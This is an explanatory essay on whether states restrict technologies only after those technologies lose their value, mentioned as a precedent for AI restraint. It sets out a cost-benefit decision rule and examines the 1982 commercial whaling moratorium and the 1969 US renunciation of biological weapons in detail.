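# Restraint adopted only after a technology had lost its economic or military value

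## What does it mean to say that restraint followed obsolescence?

Technological restraint is a decision by a state, a group of states or a firm to stop or limit the development, possession or use of a technology. It can be a treaty, a national law or a government's unilateral policy. Such decisions are more common than they may seem. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas lists many candidates, from radiological weapons to nuclear-powered aircraft, and notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had undertaken or considered.

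Why states give up a technology is disputed. ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), a series of essays on military history, starts from the account taught in many schools, that the world's nations banned chemical weapons after the First World War because they found them too horrible. A less flattering explanation is that states give up what they no longer need. Obsolescence is the loss of a technology's economic or military value to its users, usually because something else does the job as well or better. If restraint generally follows obsolescence, a ban mostly confirms a decline that has already happened, and it is weak evidence that states can give up something they still want.

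People who argue about artificial intelligence have taken up this point because past bans are the obvious precedents for limits on AI. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that a technology is easy to constrain when substitutes work about as well for nearly the same price. Countries could turn away from nuclear power because they had coal, natural gas and hydroelectricity, but they kept nuclear weapons because no substitute came close. The three run a start-up that works on automation, so they have an interest in concluding that nobody can stop it. But Lamberth and Scharre, who want arms control to succeed, reach a similar view of weapons in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. They observe that nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, yet poison gas is the one most of the world has renounced, and they attribute this to the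 difference in military value.

The ban on commercial whaling is one of three standard examples. The International Whaling Commission, which governments had formed in 1946 to limit whaling, agreed to the ban in 1982, and it took effect in 1986. By then, the argument goes, petroleum products and vegetable oils had replaced whale oil.

In 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States. The country already had a large nuclear arsenal and, according to the usual account, did not need a second, less predictable means of mass killing.

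In 1995 states extended a treaty on conventional weapons with a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The usual explanation is that armies had little use for such weapons.

### Four ways to be worth little

A technology can lose its value because a substitute appears, meaning another product, weapon or method that serves the same purpose. Kerosene was a substitute for whale oil in lamps.

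A technology can also be redundant, meaning that another system its owner keeps anyway already achieves the larger aim, even if the two have little in common. For example, a government that deters its enemies with nuclear missiles may gain almost nothing by adding biological weapons, even though the missiles aren't a replacement for them in the usual sense.

A technology can also lose its value because the resource it depends on runs out. Whaling ships are worth little if there are too few whales to pay for the voyage, even if people still want the oil. In *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice*, Messinger and Trembath mention a small economic literature that attributes the nineteenth-century decline in sperm whaling to limits on supply. They reject that explanation and attribute the decline to substitution. The difference matters because, if scarcity caused the decline, hunting could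 become valuable again when the whale population recovered.

Finally, a weapon may have been marginal, meaning that it never added much to what its owner already had. Poison gas in the First World War is a plausible example. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, estimates that gas caused considerably less than one percent of the war's battle deaths and that armies used more than a ton of it, on average, for each person killed. It says most of the armies were quite happy to be rid of it. A marginal weapon cannot, strictly speaking, become obsolete, because it had no great value to lose. Restraint on such a weapon follows low value rather than a fall in value, and writers who cite the standard examples often fail to distinguish the two.

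### Forgone benefit

What a user gives up under a restriction is not the whole value of the technology, because the user can turn to the next best thing. The forgone benefit is

B = V − S

where V is the value of the technology to the user and S is the value of the best available substitute.

Economic historians have long used a similar quantity, the social saving. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, defines an innovation's social saving as the extra amount that society would have to pay, without the innovation, to do what it now does. This is the difference in unit cost multiplied by the quantity consumed. If a million people get for $8 something that used to cost $10, the saving is $2 million. Robert Fogel introduced the idea in the early 1960s in a study of American railroads. According to Chicago Booth Review's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* (2013), Fogel simulated the canals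 that Americans would have dug if the railroad had never existed, and worked out what transport would have cost on them. He found that output per person in 1890 was only a few percent higher with railroads than it would have been without them. Railroads carried an enormous share of the country's goods, so V was huge, but S was nearly as large, which made B modest.

Such estimates are fragile because S describes a world that did not happen. *Railroad Redux* (2001), published by the Minneapolis Fed, reports that two economists there reexamined the question and found that the railroads' contribution may have been much greater than Fogel concluded. The method also has a known bias, because it assumes that people would buy the same quantity at the old price, when in fact they would buy less. Leunig shows that the error grows with the size of the improvement. If demand has an elasticity of −1,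 so that people spend the same total whatever the price, the true gain to consumers is 95 percent of the social saving when an innovation cuts the price by 10 percent, but only 26 percent when it cuts the price by 90 percent. Such a calculation will therefore tend to exaggerate what users would lose by giving up a transformative technology, even if the figure for the cost of the alternative is accurate.

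B has to be the benefit to whoever decides on restraint, which may differ from the benefit to society. AI Impacts, a research group, studied geoengineering, nuclear power and deliberate infection in vaccine trials, all cases where the value at stake for society was very large. Its paper *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates the real temptation at $10 billion to $1 trillion, because it is unclear how much of the value any single actor could have captured.

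### A decision rule

With that in hand, the reasoning behind the claim fits in one line. A state accepts a restriction when

B + C < H + P

C is the loss the state expects if others cheat. H is the harm the state itself expects to avoid through the restriction, and P is the political gain from accepting the restriction, such as approval at home or standing abroad.

In an invented example, a technology is worth V = 100 to a state, the expected loss from cheating is C = 10, and harm avoided and political gain together come to H + P = 20. If the best substitute is worth only S = 20, the forgone benefit is 80. The state would lose 90 by accepting the restriction and gain 20, so it refuses. If engineers improve the substitute to S = 95, the forgone benefit drops to 5 and the total loss to 15, so the state accepts. The loss equals the gain at S = 90, and the state accepts once the substitute is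 worth more than that.

V was 100 throughout, because the technology worked as well on the day of the ban as it had before. Only the alternative changed. Obsolescence is relative to alternatives in this sense: whale oil burned as brightly after kerosene arrived as it had before. A technology can therefore be obsolete for one state and valuable to another at the same time, if only one of them has the substitute. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, summarises the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's list of eight factors that influence whether a weapons ban succeeds, which include both a weapon's uniqueness and its proven usefulness.

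CFCs, the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer, are a clear example of restraint following obsolescence, at least in the accounts quoted in *What does it take to ban a thing?*, a forum post by a self-described non-expert. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. The United States opposed a ban until 1986, when DuPont had developed alternatives, and then led the push for one. European governments resisted until their own companies also had substitutes.

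Under the rule, a state can still accept restrictions on a valuable technology. With S still at 20, the state in the example would accept if H + P rose above 90. Even with the good substitute, at S = 95, it would refuse if C rose from 10 to 20, so inspection can matter as much as obsolescence. The narrower historical claim is that a fall in B changed the decision in the well-known cases, rather than a rise in H or P or a drop in C.

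H covers only harm to the state itself, and the rule counts concern for others only through P, for example when voters reward it. A government that gave up a large B purely for the sake of strangers would break the rule. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes the opposite of the claim, a case in which an actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not directly affect that actor.

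The most similar published theory to the claim that restraint followed obsolescence comes from environmental politics. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, sort countries by how much a pollutant harms them and how much it would cost them to cut it. Countries with high harm and low costs should push for strict agreements, and those with low harm and high costs should resist them. When technical progress lowers the costs, reluctant countries should become more willing to agree. The predictions largely held for the ozone layer. For acid rain they held only for the countries expected to push, and when another researcher applied the scheme to climate policy, 11 of 24 countries behaved as predicted. Costs and benefits evidently explain some of how states behave, but they don't predict every state's position correctly.

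### Why governments might wait

Governments may leave a technology alone until it has lost its value, even if it does more harm than good overall, partly because of who would lose from a ban. While the technology is valuable, the losers are a few firms or military services with a great deal at stake, and the gains are spread thinly over everyone else. Knowledge Problem's *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs* traces this argument to E. E. Schattschneider's study of American tariffs and Mancur Olson's later work on collective action. Schattschneider found that the interests for and against a tariff were about equal in theory, but that the pressure on Congress was wildly unequal. A set of lecture slides from the University of Chicago (2023) gives a small model of the argument. A citizen with a modest stake will lobby only if lobbying costs less than half of that stake. If it costs between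 half and two-thirds, two such citizens would each come out ahead if both lobbied, but neither does. Even if the public still doesn't lobby, obsolescence removes the obstacle to a ban, because an industry has little reason to defend a product it no longer needs. DuPont even stood to profit from a ban once it had alternatives to sell.

The other reason to delay restraint is that rivals may not show it. Lamberth and Scharre recall that before the United Kingdom, France and the Soviet Union ratified the 1925 protocol against gas warfare, they declared that it would cease to bind them if any one country failed to comply. They argue that fear of retaliation in kind does more than legal status to keep states to an agreement. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies the same worry to AI, where a developer that holds back while competitors advance may not survive.

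The temptation to cheat also depends on how much an agreement demands. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries begin with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent. Something similar should hold for bans on technologies. A rival gains little by secretly keeping a weapon that has lost its value, so C tends to fall along with B, and obsolescence makes agreement easier in two ways. The strategist Colin Gray concluded that arms control is impossible when it is needed and unnecessary when it is possible, which Bauer reports as the arms control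 paradox.

### Three tests

A fair test of the claim needs evidence of the technology's value that is independent of the ban, such as prices, catches, budgets or war plans. If we treat the ban itself as proof that the technology was worth little, the claim becomes true by definition. Maas warns that when a state turns down a promising technology because of its risks, people later tend to assume that the technology was never viable and that the state would otherwise have raced for it. Once there is independent evidence, the test can look at when the restraint came, the reasons for it, and who held out.

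The timing test requires that a technology lost its value before governments restricted it. If it was still valuable then, that counts against the claim, and it counts more if substitutes came later because the restriction had created a market for them. The writer Ed Conway believes this happened with whaling, and Messinger and Trembath dispute it. A government may also act because it expects a substitute, so the date when officials had good reason to expect one may matter more than the date when it went on sale. A weapon that was always marginal fails the strict form of the test, because its value never fell.

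The claim passes the reasons test only if the people who made the decision cited the technology's low value at the time. It is weaker if their records show that they still thought the technology useful and gave it up because of its dangers, treaty obligations or public pressure. Maas finds a few cases where this seems to have happened, and others where officials judged a technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant. Private papers should count for more than speeches, because a government that drops a useless weapon has reason to present the decision as a moral one, and an official trying to win over reluctant generals has reason to understate the weapon's value.

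The holdouts test compares states with each other. If value drives restraint, states that still valued the technology should have refused the restriction or cheated on it, and those with little to lose should have joined. In a Politico article quoted in *What does it take to ban a thing?*, a British colonel asks the writer why the Norwegians favour a ban on a certain weapon, then answers, "Because they don't have any." According to the article, 162 countries had signed the ban on land mines and 108 the ban on cluster munitions, while the United States, China, Russia and India, the likeliest users of both, had stayed out. The claim would be weakened if a state with a high B joined and kept its word without a payment or a threat to account for it, or if states that had no use for the technology refused to join. This test is the slowest to settle because a state that signs and secretly cheats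 looks the same as one that complies until somebody finds out.

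## Did commercial whaling end because whales were no longer worth hunting?

Whalers killed most of their whales between 1859, when drillers struck oil in Pennsylvania, and 1982, when the International Whaling Commission voted for its moratorium. These dates don't fit the common account, in which petroleum replaced whale oil, whaling stopped paying, and governments then banned it. Whaling lost its value first as a source of lamp oil and about a century later as a source of fat and lubricants, and only the second decline ended in a ban.

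### The market for lamp oil

Nineteenth-century whalers sold two kinds of oil. Sperm oil, from sperm whales, burned brightly, had no smell and stayed liquid in the cold, so cities bought it for street lamps and lighthouses. Ordinary whale oil, from species such as the right whale, stank and gave a poorer light, but many households could afford it. In *Product Markets*, Davis, Gallman and Gleiter (1997) traced what happened to both in the United States.

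Coal gas was whale oil's first serious new competitor. In 1846 the United States cut the duty on British cannel coal, the kind that gas works needed, from $1.75 to $0.40 a ton. The New York Gas Company switched to it in 1849 and lowered its rate from 70 cents per hundred cubic feet to 60, and eventually to 40. Whalers lost the gas works, which had been buying whale oil as a raw material, and the city households that gave up their lamps for gas. The country's gas was worth about a quarter as much as its refined whale and fish oils in 1850, and twice as much in 1860. Even New Bedford, the leading whaling port, opened a gas plant in 1853, and the plant's first two presidents came from whaling families.

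Other lamp fuels improved in the same decades. Camphene, a redistilled turpentine, burned brightly without a smell, though it sometimes exploded. In the late 1830s soap makers in Cincinnati found that heating lard with an alkali produced an oil that flowed easily in a lamp, and in 1862 American lighthouses replaced sperm oil with lard oil. Davis and colleagues calculate the whale fishery's share of the combined value of the fishery and all the trades that competed with it, including candles, soap, vegetable oils and gas. That share fell from 35 percent in 1850 to 12 percent in 1860 and to less than 1 percent in 1890. Much of the fall came before petroleum from wells reached the market, although refiners were already selling kerosene made from coal.

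Petroleum then undercut everything else. These are average January wholesale prices in Philadelphia, in dollars a gallon:

| | 1850s | 1860s | 1870s | 1880s | 1890s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sperm oil | 1.63 | 2.65 | 1.63 | 1.02 | 0.52 |
| Whale oil | 0.80 | 1.06 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Lard oil | 0.94 | 1.26 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Refined petroleum | – | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Whaling was still a good business in the 1850s. Prices held up, New Bedford sent out more voyages than before, and the average voyage made a higher profit than in the 1840s. Machinery had replaced lamps as the main use for sperm oil. An official of the 1860 census estimated that each cotton or woollen spindle used about half a gallon a year. At that rate, New England's cotton mills alone would have needed more sperm oil than the whole country had. After 1845, very little sperm oil was left for American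 lamps.

By the end of the nineteenth century, the American fleet depended mainly on baleen, the flexible plates in the mouths of some whales, which was used in corsets. A pound of it cost about 12 cents in 1823 and $3.12 in 1887. The fleet then shrank without any ban, so its decline is a fairly clean example of obsolescence, but not of restraint that followed from obsolescence.

### Margarine, soap and the factory ship

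The Norwegian whaling industry grew while the American one shrank. Davis, Gallman and Gleiter, in *Modern Whaling* (1997), attribute its growth to very low costs. In 1868 the Norwegian whaler Svend Foyn began hunting with a cannon that fired an explosive harpoon from the bow of a small steamship. It could kill rorquals, the group that includes blue and fin whales, which were too fast and strong for men in rowing boats. A steam winch kept the carcass from sinking, and a crew of six to twelve could do the work.

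New demand for whale oil arose early in the twentieth century, when chemists learned to hydrogenate it into a solid fat with no fishy taste and manufacturers began to use it in soap and margarine. According to Holt's *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, whale oil was the prime source of glycerine for explosives during the First World War. From 1929 manufacturers could make good margarine from whale oil alone. The historian Kurkpatrick Dorsey, whom Fielding quotes, explains that food manufacturers kept buying whale oil because "human beings couldn't eat petroleum". Between 1932 and 1936, whale oil made up 37 percent of the content of British margarine and 13 percent of that of British soap, according to figures reproduced on the environmental website Resilience.

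Until the mid-1920s, whalers had to process carcasses on shore or in a sheltered bay, often under a British licence. In 1925 a factory ship with a stern ramp began hauling whales aboard on the open sea. The Antarctic catch rose from 10,488 whales that year to 40,201 in 1931.

This was more oil than the market could absorb, and the price collapsed. The Norwegian fleet stayed home the following season, and from 1932 the companies set themselves quotas that cut the catch by about a third. Holt, who studied these negotiations, thinks the aims were to protect profits and keep newcomers out, and that talk of conservation was mostly a pretext. The arrangement broke down later in the decade as Germany and Japan expanded their fleets. Whalers thus limited their catch when each whale was worth less than before, but they did it to bring the price back up.

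The scale of the hunt became clear only much later. *Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) estimates that industrial whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales between 1900 and 1999, about two million of them in the Southern Hemisphere. Davis and colleagues put the nineteenth-century toll at more than 350,000. The largest catches came after governments had set up the whaling commission to manage the industry. *Managing Leviathan* (Clapham, 2016) reports that whalers took almost 614,000 whales in the 1950s and more than 700,000 in the 1960s.

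### The Soviet catch

That total includes catches the Soviet Union concealed. Rocha and colleagues estimate that the Soviet Union killed 534,204 whales and did not report 178,811 of them, about a third, to the commission. Soviet fleets killed more than 48,000 humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere, but officials reported only 2,710.

Soviet fleets also altered the details of the whales they did report. According to the American fisheries agency (NOAA Fisheries 2014), in the North Pacific in 1970–71 they killed more than 9,000 female sperm whales but reported fewer than 1,800, and killed 5,700 males but reported 12,300. The commission concluded that hunters were taking too many males. In 1972 it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift hunting towards the smaller females, which were the ones that actually needed protection.

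Soviet whaling is hard to explain by what the whales were worth. Ivashchenko and Clapham's *Too Much Is Never Enough* attributes it to the state planning system, which set high production targets whether or not whale stocks could sustain them. Inverse reports that crews wasted much of the fat and meat in their hurry and doubts that the industry ever made a profit. Captains with targets to meet had a reason to kill whales even when the products were nearly worthless.

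The corrected records also move the peak of world whaling to 1964, according to Inverse, from the 1937–38 season given in older histories. Whalers killed 91,783 whales in 1964, and Soviet ships killed about 40 percent of them. Any explanation of whaling's decline therefore has to account for the years after 1964.

### Scarcity and rising incomes

One explanation is that whalers ran out of whales they could catch cheaply. Suppose that there are N whales on a hunting ground and that a catcher boat takes a fraction q of them each day. If the boat costs c a day to run, each whale costs

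c / (qN)

and the hunt pays only while the price of a whale is higher than that. In an invented example, a boat costs $20,000 a day and a whale sells for $10,000. When the boat takes four whales a day, each costs $5,000 and the owner does well. If the stock falls to a quarter of its former size, the boat takes one a day, that whale costs $20,000, and the owner loses money. The price hasn't changed and no substitute has appeared.

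Whalers delayed the point at which hunting was no longer worthwhile by changing species. Until the early 1970s, the International Whaling Commission set its Antarctic limit in blue whale units, in which one blue whale counted as two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. A fleet could fill its quota with whichever species was most profitable. Whalers hunted blue whales until there were too few, then moved to fin whales and then to sei whales. The total catch stayed high while one stock after another collapsed.

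The usual explanation for why whaling companies destroyed their own supply is competition, since any whale one company spares, another will kill. But Holt describes a result from the mid-1970s by the mathematician Colin Clark that applies even without rivals. If a stock grows more slowly than other investments, a sole owner makes more money by using it up. For example, the owner of a whale stock worth $100 million that grows by 4 percent a year could take $4 million worth of whales every year forever, or kill them all, invest the proceeds at 8 percent and earn $8 million a year. (This ignores that prices fall and costs rise as the hunt goes on, which is why the most profitable plan is usually to run the stock down gradually.) Holt concludes that the quota negotiations of the 1960s were, whatever the delegates thought, an orderly way of winding the industry down.

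*Did regulation save the whales?* (Schneider and Pearce, 2005) argues that economics saved the whales and that the moratorium contributed little. The argument rests on an econometric analysis that Schneider and Pearce published the year before, which starts from a cycle in the catch records. As stocks of the most profitable species declined, its catch fell and the catch of a replacement species rose. The combined catch peaked in the early 1960s and then fell, well before international agreements had much effect.

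The two economists then estimated the influence of declining stocks, substitute products, environmentalism and rising incomes, and found that stocks and incomes mattered most. Smaller stocks made each whale more expensive to catch, as in the formula above. Higher incomes reduced demand for whale products, as happens with what economists call inferior goods. Regulation followed the fall in catches. Substitutes contributed to the decline, but less than is commonly claimed.

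The timing looks reliable, since the corrected Soviet data still put the peak in 1964. The ranking of causes is less certain. Incomes, environmental feeling and the supply of substitutes all rose in rich countries during the same few decades, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. A richer public may also have bought less whale margarine because it had come to care about whales, in which case the effect of income is partly an effect of opinion. Stocks and catches are hard to separate too, because each affects the other. The analysis also could not use the corrected Soviet figures for the North Pacific, which appeared only in 2013.

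The method also cannot show what whalers would have done without a moratorium once stocks had recovered enough to make hunting profitable again. Even if regulation came late, it may have prevented a revival.

### Did petroleum save the whales?

The sociologist Richard York argued in a 2017 essay, *Why Petroleum Did Not Save the Whales*, that fossil fuels made the slaughter worse. According to Resilience's summary, York argues that factory ships could not have existed without engines and fuel-powered freezers, and that whaling companies looked for new products to sell when old markets closed. Between 1900 and the middle of 1962, industrial whalers killed as many sperm whales as whalers had in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries together, and they killed as many again in the next ten years. Chris Smaje makes the same point in Resilience's *Why Oil Didn’t Save the Whales* (2020), noting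 that whalers took more than 8,000 sperm whales in 1950, over three times as many as in 1850.

Ed Conway agrees, and also credits the whaling bans with bringing about the replacements for sperm oil. Messinger and Trembath accept that petroleum made the larger hunt possible, but they dispute the order of events as that hunt ended.

By then sperm oil's most important use was in lubricants for machines that work under extreme pressure. Messinger and Trembath draw on the lubricant industry's own writing from the time. At a trade meeting in 1971, P. F. Thompson, who had worked on such additives for 20 years, reported that replacements now matched sperm oil on performance for the price and that most were already in industrial use. Another speaker called them equal or better. In 1972, a Chevron chemist wrote that replacing sperm oil was more a matter of economics than of chemistry. A month later,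 Congress passed the Marine Mammal Protection Act, which largely stopped Americans from killing marine mammals or importing products made from them.

According to *The Marine Mammal Protection Act at 40* (2013), the Defense Department resisted further protection for the great whales in the early 1970s because it was worried about its supply of sperm oil for submarines and other military engines. The act passed after a synthetic oil had become available. This is the best evidence in the history of whaling for the claim that restraint follows obsolescence, because an agency that needed the product opposed protection until it had a substitute.

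The sequence is less clear than Messinger and Trembath suggest. They date American restrictions from 1972, but the Endangered Species Conservation Act was passed in 1969. In 1970 the government used it to list the sperm whale and several other large whales as endangered, which restricted imports. The lubricant makers who met in 1971 therefore already had a legal reason to look for replacements, as Conway's account would predict. One contributor to that meeting warned that relatively few of the replacements had all the qualities of sperm oil. Yet in 1939 a chemist at Gulf Oil had patented a treatment that worked on both artificial and natural sperm oils. If the chemistry had been more or less available for thirty years, something else made the industry switch around 1970, possibly the price, the law or the expectation of more law.

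York and Conway are right that petroleum did not save whales in the twentieth century and that it helped kill far more of them. Messinger and Trembath are right that working replacements for sperm oil existed before the 1972 act, and certainly before 1982. They are also right that jojoba oil, which Conway cites as a replacement, caught on commercially only in the late 1980s. But they don't establish that technology ended whaling in general. Sperm oil is chemically a wax and cannot be hydrogenated, so it served a separate market from the oil used in margarine, and a better gear lubricant did not affect demand for whale meat. Substitutes for almost every whale product existed long before 1982, as Smaje notes, so their existence alone cannot explain why the ban came when it did.

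### The vote of 1982

By the late 1970s most of the old whaling countries had left the Antarctic. Those that remained depended on frozen meat instead of oil. Holt describes this shift happening during the quota negotiations of the 1960s, with the market for meat overwhelmingly in Japan. Japan had also expanded into the Antarctic for oil, but the Japanese had long eaten whale, whereas Foyn had tried to sell the meat to Norwegians and failed. Japanese companies could therefore still make money from the meat when oil no longer covered the cost of a voyage.

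The trade in whaling fleets fits this account. From the 1950s through the late 1960s, Japan bought fleets from British, Norwegian and Dutch owners. Ivashchenko and Clapham report that after 1962 it bought them mainly for the catch quotas that came with them. The European companies, which had no good market for whale meat, were selling out to Japanese companies that did. By 1978, Japan and the Soviet Union were taking 80 percent of the commission members' catch.

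Meanwhile, Australia and the United States had stopped whaling and now favoured conservation, and other countries joined the commission to oppose whaling. In 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from 1986. The change needed three-quarters of the votes cast for or against, or 24 of 32, so it passed with one vote to spare.

Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted against the International Whaling Commission's 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling. All seven still had whalers, though the value of whaling varied among them. Japan had a domestic market for whale meat, and countries that exported the meat depended on Japanese buyers. Norway had a fleet of small boats that hunted minke whales, a smaller species that the big companies had ignored for decades. The Soviet Union had only one factory fleet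 left, and it was expensive to run.

For most of the 25 countries on the other side, the forgone benefit in the decision rule was close to zero, and they had something to gain from voters who cared about whales. The moratorium was therefore partly self-restraint, but mainly an attempt by states that did not hunt whales to restrain the few that did.

The countries that voted for the moratorium could not force whaling countries to stop. Under the whaling convention, a member that objects to a decision in time is not bound by it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union had all voted against the moratorium and then objected to it, so its success depended on whether they chose to comply.

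### Whaling after the moratorium

The Soviet Union stopped commercial whaling in 1987. Ivashchenko and Clapham cite both the moratorium and the cost of maintaining the fleet as reasons. Norway also paused, but in July 1992 it announced a return to commercial whaling under its objection to the moratorium. Iceland said in December 1991 that it would leave the commission. It rejoined in 2002 with a reservation against the moratorium and resumed whaling in 2003.

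Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters. It then used another clause of the convention, which lets members kill whales for scientific research, and from 1987 it killed hundreds of whales a year in the Antarctic. Australia and New Zealand challenged this before the International Court of Justice. In 2014 the court ruled that the Antarctic programme was not for the purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to end it. Japan designed a new programme, and its fleet killed 333 minke whales in the season that began in late 2015. In 2019 Japan left the commission, ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed openly commercial whaling in its own waters. It added fin whales to the permitted species in 2024. Iceland issued new five-year whaling licences in December 2024.

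These are small hunts by historical standards. *Sink or Swim* (2009), a report by the conservation groups WWF and WDCS, counts more than 31,000 whales killed for commercial purposes since 1986, including those taken under scientific permits. That is about 1,350 a year, or 1.5 percent of the catch in 1964. The long-run series from Our World in Data (2026) can make the drop look slightly smaller than it was, because it includes subsistence hunting by indigenous communities only after 1990.

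The remaining hunts may not make money. WWF and WDCS, which both oppose whaling, cited anecdotal evidence that the hunts would not be viable without large government subsidies, but said nobody had yet done a full economic analysis.

### Timing, reasons and holdouts

The moratorium came after commercial whaling had already declined. The world catch had peaked 18 years before the vote, and by the 1980s Antarctic whaling was a fairly small business. The main cause of the decline was the destruction of the stocks, followed by changing demand, and petroleum had little direct effect on either. Earlier restraint also caused some of the decline. The International Whaling Commission gave blue whales complete protection in 1965, adopted quotas for separate species in 1970 and agreed in 1972 to put international observers on ships. Whalers were still taking tens of thousands of whales a year when these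 limits began, so they were not giving up something worthless. The blue whale rule came closest to that, because so few blue whales were left to catch.

Governments gave mixed reasons. The article *Whales* quotes a 1979 declaration by Australia, which had been a major whaling country, that harpooning such intelligent animals offended many people and was also "without any valid economic purpose". The declaration doesn't show whether Australia would have acted on the moral reason alone. The American case is more informative because the Defense Department's objection shows that someone weighed the loss. Smaje, however, thinks the moratorium would have been less likely without Greenpeace and other campaigners, who sent small boats between the harpoons and the whales. Low value may have made the whalers easy to outvote, but it doesn't explain why so many countries with no stake in whaling wanted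 a vote at all.

The countries that voted no all had an industry to lose, as the claim predicts. Their later conduct is harder to reconcile with it. The Soviet Union defended a fleet that may never have made a profit, and Japan, Norway and Iceland have kept small industries going for decades despite considerable harm to their diplomatic relations. These governments may plausibly value coastal jobs, or the principle that outsiders should not decide what they take from the sea, and such things can count towards what a state would give up. But people who say that whaling had lost its value do not usually mean these things, and if we count whatever a government defends as value, no holdout could ever be evidence against the claim.

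## Did nuclear weapons make biological weapons redundant in 1969?

In November 1969 the United States gave up its biological weapons, before any treaty required it to and without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Unlike most of the states that voted against whaling in 1982, which had no whalers, it was giving up something it had. The usual explanation is that its nuclear arsenal had made biological weapons redundant. The government has since declassified many of the papers behind the decision, so we can compare what officials told each other with what they told the public.

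The Allies wanted biological weapons before they had nuclear ones. In 1944 Winston Churchill asked the United States for half a million germ bombs, to use if Germany used germ weapons against Britain first. The Americans built a large factory in Indiana, which was still preparing for production when the war ended. The arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker recounts this in *Biological warfare*, his review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ed Regis's popular history of the American programme.

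By the late 1960s the Army had a biological weapons laboratory in Maryland, a test site in Utah, a factory in Arkansas and an arsenal meant to kill people, make them ill or destroy crops. Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, explain that military doctrine treated the lethal weapons as a deterrent, to be used in retaliation for a biological attack if the president approved. The United States reserved the right to use the other weapons first, but its policy on them was vague.

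The dates fit poorly with a simple redundancy argument. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952 and built the Arkansas factory in 1953. *Preventing a Biological Arms Race* (Wright, 1990) describes the armed forces and the CIA taking up chemical and biological weapons to an unprecedented degree in the 1950s and 1960s. The two arsenals grew side by side for more than fifteen years. Missiles and submarines made nuclear forces more dependable during the 1960s, which may have made other weapons of mass killing seem less necessary, but that doesn't explain why the government acted in 1969 rather than, say, 1964.

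### Criticism at home and abroad

Most of the public anger in the late 1960s was about chemicals. American forces in Vietnam were using herbicides and tear gas on a large scale, and in 1967 thousands of scientists petitioned President Lyndon Johnson about it. In 1968 an open-air test of nerve gas in Utah went wrong and killed about 3,000 sheep nearby. Critics tended to attack chemical and biological warfare together, under the abbreviation CBW, so biological weapons shared the blame for accidents and battlefield uses that didn't involve them.

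Congress held hearings in the spring of 1969 on how the Army moved, tested and disposed of chemical weapons. Wright reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee then voted to cut all $16 million for research on offensive chemical and biological weapons. In August, amendments to the same bill banned open-air tests of lethal agents and required the secretary of defense to report to Congress twice a year on the programme's spending.

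The United States also faced international pressure. In July 1969 UN Secretary-General U Thant appealed to all countries to get rid of such weapons. Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons alone, while the Soviet bloc wanted one that also covered chemical weapons. The American ambassador to the UN, Charles Yost, warned Washington that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if it had no position to defend.

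### The review

Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, asked for a review on 30 April 1969. He told Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that he was increasingly worried about the structure of the programmes, the policy behind them and the government's "public posture" on them. On 23 May Kissinger gave Nixon the uncertainty of existing policy and rising public concern as reasons for a review. He ordered the study on 28 May in *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (Kissinger, 1969), asking it to cover the threat, how useful the weapons were and in what circumstances, and how they affected America's standing abroad.

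The review, usually called NSSM 59, went slowly. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the declassified papers, shows that Kissinger extended the deadline from early September to early October because the Pentagon's contribution was late. It also shows that Laird told his staff over the summer to stop using the term CBW because it lumped together two separate programmes. The distinction mattered because, as long as officials treated the weapons as one subject, any concession on biological weapons would look like a first step towards giving up nerve gas.

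When the Pentagon did give its views, they contradicted each other. Laird's office wanted to keep only defensive research on biological weapons, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep the full capability, including lethal weapons.

Nixon's scientific advisers agreed with Laird's office and wanted to go further. A separate study by the President's Science Advisory Committee recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy the existing stocks. On 22 October the president's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, sent Kissinger the findings and endorsed them. According to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), DuBridge also urged Nixon to publicize any renunciation extensively to overcome public cynicism about earlier policy.

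Kissinger was also hearing from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and an old friend. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, Meselson remembers meeting Kissinger at Boston airport shortly after Kissinger's appointment and offering to write him some papers.

### The military case against the weapons

The staff of the National Security Council, where the president and his senior officials settle military and foreign policy, condensed the review into ten top-secret pages for a meeting on 30 October. They wrote that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility" because commanders could not predict or control the effects well, the weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war, and they were too slow to be useful in retaliation.

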